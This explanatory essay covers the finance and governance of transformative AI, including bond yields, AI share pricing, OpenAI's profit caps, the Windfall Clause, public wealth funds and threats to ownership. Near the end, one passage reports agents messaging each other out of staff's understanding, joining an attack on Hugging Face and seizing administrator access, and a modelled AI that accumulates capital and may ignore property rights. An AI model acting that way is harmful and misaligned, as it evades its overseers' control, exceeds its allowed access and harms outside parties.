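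Bond traders may not believe in transformative AI. If they are wrong, someone who believes in it could profit by selling borrowed long-term bonds and buying them back after the price falls. A 30-year bond with a single payment at the end loses 59% of its value when its yield rises from 3% to 6%. But the trader might have to wait years for others to change their minds, and would have little use for money made just before human extinction. Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are investing tens of billions of dollars because they believe AI will soon cause something like another Industrial Revolution. That is still small compared with the market for government bonds.

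Rates could also stay low if most of the gains go to a few people. In the Ramsey rule, the interest rate depends on how fast the consumption of bond buyers grows, and it may not grow with the economy. If bond buyers are mostly workers who expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year, then with p at 1% and h at 1 the interest rate is zero, however fast everyone else gets richer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, the safe rate falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. The thought experiment might well resemble this case, because its single owner could receive much of the gain.

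An earlier model by the same economist, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives nearly the opposite result. In it, AI takes over people's work and the income goes to households according to their wealth at the time, so households compete to be rich before AI arrives. Maresca (2025) finds that this competition could raise one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. Expecting AI could therefore raise or lower rates, depending on how the gains are distributed.

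Risk keeps safe rates down even when people share the gains. Wachter and Wachter forecast much faster growth, but because of this risk they expect the safe rate to rise by only about half a percentage point and the extra return on stocks to rise by about three percentage points.

An extra dollar might also matter just as much to people as they get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that if inventors keep creating new goods that people badly want, growth may give people no reason to save less. The same is true if people care only about how much they consume compared with others, and everyone's consumption rises together. Neither exception applies to the risk of extinction, which should raise rates either way.

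### Bond yields around new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how US bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

They then split the releases by how the forecast date for general AI moved on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The date moved earlier around the release of 17 models, and yields fell significantly. It moved later around the other 13 releases, and yields barely changed. The pattern mostly held when they dropped individual releases or controlled for other economic news.

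In a standard model where everyone shares the same risks, the falls would mean that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme event such as extinction by about 0.1 percentage points. It seems odd that faster AI progress would do either. Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations, including gains that go to people who don't set bond prices, rich households that save most of their gains, and faster growth that makes government debt safer. The price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against the last explanation.

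The study is good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it doesn't explain the overall path of yields. Thirty lasting falls of 0.1 percentage points would have lowered yields by 3 points, yet yields rose, so either the effect wore off or other news outweighed it. The results still undermine the simple version of Chow and colleagues' argument, which implies that good news about AI should have pushed yields up.

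### AI shares as insurance

The value of a payoff also depends on how rich the investor is when it arrives. Suppose an investor's h is 2. Next year there is a 5% chance that a boom doubles her consumption and a 5% chance that she loses her job and her consumption halves. An extra dollar would be worth a quarter as much to her in the boom as it is today, and four times as much if she lost her job. Ignoring impatience, an asset that pays $100 only in the boom is worth $1.25 to her today, while one that pays $100 only if she loses her job is worth $20, even though both pay $5 on average.

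How much investors will pay for an AI firm's shares depends on the circumstances in which its profits arrive. If the profits arrive when everybody is getting rich, investors will pay less for each expected dollar. If they arrive because AI has taken the investors' jobs, investors will pay more, since the shares insure them against that loss. They might then accept a low expected return, which would make it cheaper for the firm to raise money.

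Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models the second case. Each year there is a small chance of a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves a typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI shares rise 3.2-fold, while other firms' dividends rise only 1.2-fold. Households can buy listed AI shares but not founders' stakes or shares in firms that don't exist yet. With h at 4, prices as a multiple of dividends are:

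| Yearly chance of the leap | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

If the yearly chance of such a leap is 1%, investors pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. Most of the extra price is for the insurance rather than the faster growth. If the household shared fully in the gains, Chen's formula would make AI shares only about 4% more expensive than others. The chance of extinction also reduces the difference, because investors who die can't use the insurance. If a fifth of such leaps caused extinction, AI shares at the 1% chance would sell for 20.5 times dividends and other shares for 12.

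AI agents wrote the paper from Chen's outline, except for a preface and most of an appendix, and Chen corrected a few errors himself. He says that one of its formal results, on when households would block AI development, is wrong as stated. The prices in the table don't depend on that result, but they do depend on the assumption that AI shares pay out when ordinary households become poorer. If competition passed most of AI's value to users, listed AI firms might earn very little while people still lost their jobs, and AI shares would then fail as insurance.

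It would also be too small for most workers. With the 1% chance assumed in Chen's model, $100,000 of AI shares pays about $3,800 a year in dividends, rising to about $12,000 after the leap. That would replace only about a quarter of a $50,000 salary, and most people don't have $100,000 to invest.

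## Caps, taxes and whether ownership would hold

A share is a legal claim on a company's profits. It keeps its value only while courts and governments enforce it and the company controls its own assets. The repayment condition included this risk in the fraction of profit left after tax or seizure, and the example assumed that governments would take 30%. If one firm produced as much as today's whole world, governments might want far more. OpenAI planned for extraordinarily large profits and capped investors' returns in its first contracts with them.

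### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a company in 2019 to raise money. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). It negotiated a separate cap with each later investor and expected those caps to be lower. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round.

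The company warned investors in the investment agreement that they could lose everything and that it could reinvest all its cash instead of paying them. It advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, for which the cap would be $1 billion. Suppose later share sales reduced the investor's stake to 0.1% of the company, which then built an economy-sized system. If the company kept 2.2% of $120 trillion as profit, it would earn $2.6 trillion a year. Her share would be $2.6 billion a year, so she would reach the cap in less than five months. Without a cap, her stake would be worth about $65 billion at 25 times profit.

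In that case the cap removes nearly all of her gain but only slightly weakens her reason to invest. If she requires 15% a year and has to wait 15 years, she needs to get back about eight times her money on average. If failure pays nothing and success pays the capped 100 times, the investment is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 8%. Without the cap, success would pay 6,500 times, and a chance of one in 800 would be enough. The cap therefore deters only people who think success is unlikely, though that was a reasonable view in 2019.

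According to press reports in 2023, OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise 20% a year from 2025. It would reach about 620 times the investment in 2035 and 9,500 times in 2050. For an investor who requires a 15% annual return, the present value of the maximum payout would rise with each year she waited.

In October 2025 OpenAI abandoned the caps. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all the owners now hold ordinary shares. At the time of the change, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, had 26%, Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant that gives it extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or 16.6% a year. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors.

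Replacing the caps with the 2025 stakes makes the most difference if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used Korinek's estimates to imagine an OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that value and the nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority. With the 2025 stakes, Microsoft would have $8.3 trillion and the nonprofit would have $8 trillion, plus whatever its warrant brought in.

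In less extreme futures the Foundation may do better than it would have under the caps, because then it could collect only what was left after investors received their maximum. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, estimates the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion and accepts that the Foundation can now start spending sooner. Spending has been slow so far, and in March 2026 the Foundation planned to give away at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of the stake.

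Altman explained the decision in a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, writing that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not with many good AGI companies. Competition does make enormous profits less likely. But Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* points out that investors reportedly pushed to remove the caps. They had little reason to do so if they believed they would never reach them. If one company did become dominant, as in the thought experiment, the contract written for that situation would no longer exist.

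### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a broader promise, the Windfall Clause. An AI company would commit to giving away part of its profits if they ever became a sizeable fraction of world output. In their illustrative schedule, which works like income-tax brackets, the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%.

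| Yearly profit | Donation if world output is $120 trillion | Donation if world output is $240 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $2.6 trillion | $0.29 trillion (11%) | $0.06 trillion (2%) |
| $15 trillion | $3.7 trillion (24%) | $2.5 trillion (17%) |
| $60 trillion | $26 trillion (44%) | $22 trillion (37%) |

The clause's brackets rise with world output, so a company that doubles the economy gives away less of a given profit than it would if the economy had not grown. A firm that captured only 2.2% of the value it created would give away very little under the clause.

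Signing costs a company little, because it will probably never owe anything, and it may earn some goodwill. But if the windfall arrives, the company would stand to gain trillions of dollars by escaping its promise. It could book profits in a subsidiary that never signed, or spend the money on research, which counts as a cost. A court might struggle to enforce the contract against a firm on which much of the economy depended.

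Signers would also have to compete for investors with companies that hadn't signed. A critic argued in 2023 that the clause could make a race to AGI worse. The chief executive might get to decide who receives a fortune that would otherwise go to shareholders, which would give them more reason to want the windfall. Having an independent body distribute the money would reduce this problem.

A government could put a similar schedule into its tax law, which would bind every company in the country, including those that hadn't agreed to it. Ordinary businesses would never earn enough to reach the brackets. But an AI company could move abroad to avoid the tax. Governments also answer mainly to their own citizens, so most of the world might receive none of the revenue.

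### Letting everyone invest

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading ownership by letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the one or more companies that develop AGI. The host government would regulate safety and tax profits in the usual way, but would promise not to nationalize these companies or single them out for punitive taxes. In his example with a single company, investors from any one country could own perhaps 20% of it.

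Shareholders can own most of a company without controlling it. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but he also suggests giving the 1,000-vote shares to founders or using them to reward countries that accept rules on responsible AI.

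He argues that open investment would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. It would be about 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally, and he puts it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. Both arrangements are extremely unequal, and the difference between them is fairly small. People with no savings can't buy shares, though a pension fund or government can buy them on their behalf. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest American public pension plans stand to gain from Anthropic.

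### Who would control the capital

If wages become a tiny part of income, most people will need some other claim on what the machines produce. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over the capital as well as the income from it. The table adds the Windfall Clause and Bostrom's model.

| Arrangement | Who owns the capital | Who controls it | What other people receive |
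|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Existing shareholders | Existing shareholders and their directors | Donations |
| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | Shareholders, especially those with extra votes | Public spending from ordinary taxes |
| Cash payments | Existing owners | Existing owners, within the law | Money from taxes |
| Public wealth fund | The state, for the fund's part | Officials who vote the fund's shares | Payments or public services |
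| Universal capital | Every citizen, for the distributed part | Citizens who vote their own shares | Dividends |

Under cash payments, citizens control the capital only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate its owners. Some people worry that this control wouldn't last. Workers gained political power partly because they could strike, and strikes would no longer be a threat if nobody needed their labour. Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries already make large payments to elderly and disabled people who don't work. This is somewhat reassuring, but those countries still depend on the work of most of their other citizens.

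Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme case in which each citizen is given some machines and a switch to turn them off. Turning them off would work like a strike, but it would be dangerous if the machines ran a hospital or a power grid.

A government could instead hand out cash and let people buy their own shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons it might not. People may save too little, widespread ownership protects everyone from a few over-powerful owners, and one large fund may be cheaper to run than millions of small portfolios.

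### Half the shares, or five percent

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public wealth fund of this kind in June 2026. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax in shares that would give the US Treasury half of each company. An investor who owned 1% of a company would be left with 0.5%. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the Treasury's shares, according to Sanders's Senate office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

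The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, according to a summary of the act. On $7 trillion that is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per American if all of it went on direct payments. But AI companies that reinvest their profits pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its 50% stake in each company would shrink to 30% after ten years. If the law stopped citizens from selling their personal holdings, they would receive nothing until the companies paid dividends.

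The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. A smaller public stake has more support. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, and notes that this would give the government a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit a model's release. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI hadn't said whose shares it would hand over. If the shares came from the Foundation, the charity would pay for the whole gift and the other investors would lose nothing.

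### Which taxes would still raise money

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model an economy in which production takes physical capital and cognitive work, and either people or AI can supply the cognitive work. Once AI can do all the cognitive work, software can run on whatever hardware exists, and chips, robots and other equipment become the scarce input. In the long run, the owners of that equipment receive nearly all income, while the shares going to human labour and AI software fall towards zero.

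A tax on AI services, such as a charge per token, would then raise almost nothing, but a tax on capital would still raise revenue. Investors in a firm that owns only a model would also do badly. This result assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes to output, which may not hold if one firm owns the only good model and can charge what it likes.

If a government taxes capital income at 50% and shares out the proceeds equally, the gap between what any two people get from capital falls by half. Moving half of all capital into equal personal holdings has the same effect, as long as production doesn't change. Under the tax, though, the original owners keep the capital and have a reason to hide their income, move it abroad and lobby for smaller payments. Growiec and colleagues therefore see advantages in equal holdings, or "universal capital". These holdings would also grow automatically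 with the economy, but sales would have to be restricted, or ownership would become concentrated again.

Consumption taxes might work well while wages are falling, since they don't discourage investment. But they would raise much less in an economy that reinvested most of what it produced. In the earlier example of a $240 trillion economy that consumed $34 trillion, a 20% tax on consumption would raise about $7 trillion, while a 20% tax on profit and rent would raise $46 trillion.

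### Reasons the claim might survive

Every arrangement except cash payments relies on the state respecting somebody's shares, and even cash payments depend on owners obeying tax law. One reason Bostrom gives for expecting states to respect shares is that property law is old and familiar, so it may hold up better than an institution invented for AGI. Governments can also get what they want from a strategic company without owning it. The United States buys most of its advanced weapons from private firms whose shareholders collect the profits, but it inspects their factories, restricts foreign ownership and can force them to fill its orders first.

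This is good evidence that military importance alone doesn't lead to seizure. But Bostrom points out that defence firms also protect themselves by spreading factories across key political districts. An AGI company would have few employees for its size, and voters might blame it for the loss of their jobs.

Wide shareholding would help protect the company from expropriation, because politicians, foreign governments and pensioners would all lose money if the state took it. Bostrom also suggests spreading data centres across several countries, and even making American data centres stop working unless enough other countries keep sending a coded signal. The signal requirement would make expropriation harder, but it would also let a group of foreign governments shut down much of the economy.

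Governments usually have another reason not to seize a company, since doing so frightens off investors in other companies. This protection weakens as the AI sector grows. While the sector needs outside savings to buy chips, a seizure could stop it expanding. Once it can pay for new machines out of its own output, a government could take it over and keep building without new investors.

### Reasons it might not

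Taxation and nationalization are the most familiar dangers to ownership. In June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, estimated that his administration already had stakes in about 20 companies. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, told other executives that those who want to nationalize the AI laboratories had momentum.

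These are weak grounds for expecting outright seizure. CTV News reports that the administration had been acquiring stakes by converting federal grants into shares, so those companies got something in return. But the same evidence does suggest that neither American party regards private ownership of AI companies as untouchable.

A shareholder could also lose her claim without any change in the law. Insiders might use very capable legal advice to buy out small shareholders cheaply, or pay themselves huge salaries instead of paying dividends. Some people also worry, less plausibly, that AI will make it so easy to forge records, news and phone calls that small investors could no longer tell what they own. Someone might see a fake crash on her screen, find fake articles that confirm it and sell for almost nothing. But banks, brokers and share registries all keep their own records, so a forger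 who fools one investor hasn't changed who owns the company.

The remaining danger is that the system stops serving its owners. Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which AI controls some capital of its own and respects everyone else's property. Suppose the AI starts with 1% of all capital, and its capital grows 40% a year while human-owned capital grows 5%. The AI would hold 15% of all capital after ten years and 76% after 20. By then, people would have 2.7 times as much capital as at the start, and their company shares would still be valid, but the AI might outbid them for land and energy. If the AI ignored property rights, it could set human incomes at any level, including zero.

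OpenAI has already lost control of its systems for a time. Not For Private Gain reports that agents in different test environments were exchanging messages by May 2026, and that OpenAI staff noticed but didn't understand what it meant. About 700 agents later joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems. This is far from an AI keeping a company's profits, but owners who can't reliably confine a system in a test have reason to doubt that they could control one that ran a large part of the economy.

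### The price of an insecure claim

Investors can treat the danger of losing a claim much like a higher required return. If r is the return they would want from a perfectly secure claim and q is the yearly chance of losing it completely, the return they need in the years when they still own it is

(1 + r)/(1 − q) − 1

For small risks this is roughly r + q. The table starts from a required return of 15%. It gives the profit that $1 trillion of chips with a five-year life would have to earn each year. It also gives the payoff investors would need if the firm reinvested everything for 11.5 years, the time output took to grow a hundredfold in the earlier example.

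| Yearly chance of losing the claim | Return needed | Yearly profit needed from the chips | Payoff needed after 11.5 years, per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | $298 billion | $5 |
| 2% | 17% | $315 billion | $6 |
| 5% | 21% | $342 billion | $9 |
| 10% | 28% | $393 billion | $17 |
| 20% | 44% | $523 billion | $65 |

The risk of seizure matters far more to shareholders who wait for their money than to those who get it back quickly. At a 10% yearly risk, the chips need to earn about a third more each year to compensate investors, while a payoff after 11.5 years has to be more than three times as large. Investors who fear seizure will therefore press a firm to pay dividends early, which slows its growth.

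Assuming a constant yearly chance of seizure also understates the risk to a successful firm, because governments have little reason to seize a company that loses money. Suppose an AI firm has a 10% chance of returning 100 times its investors' money and otherwise returns nothing, so they expect ten times their money on average. If they believe the government will take half the shares whenever the firm succeeds, they expect only five times their money, even though there is only a 10% chance that the government takes anything.
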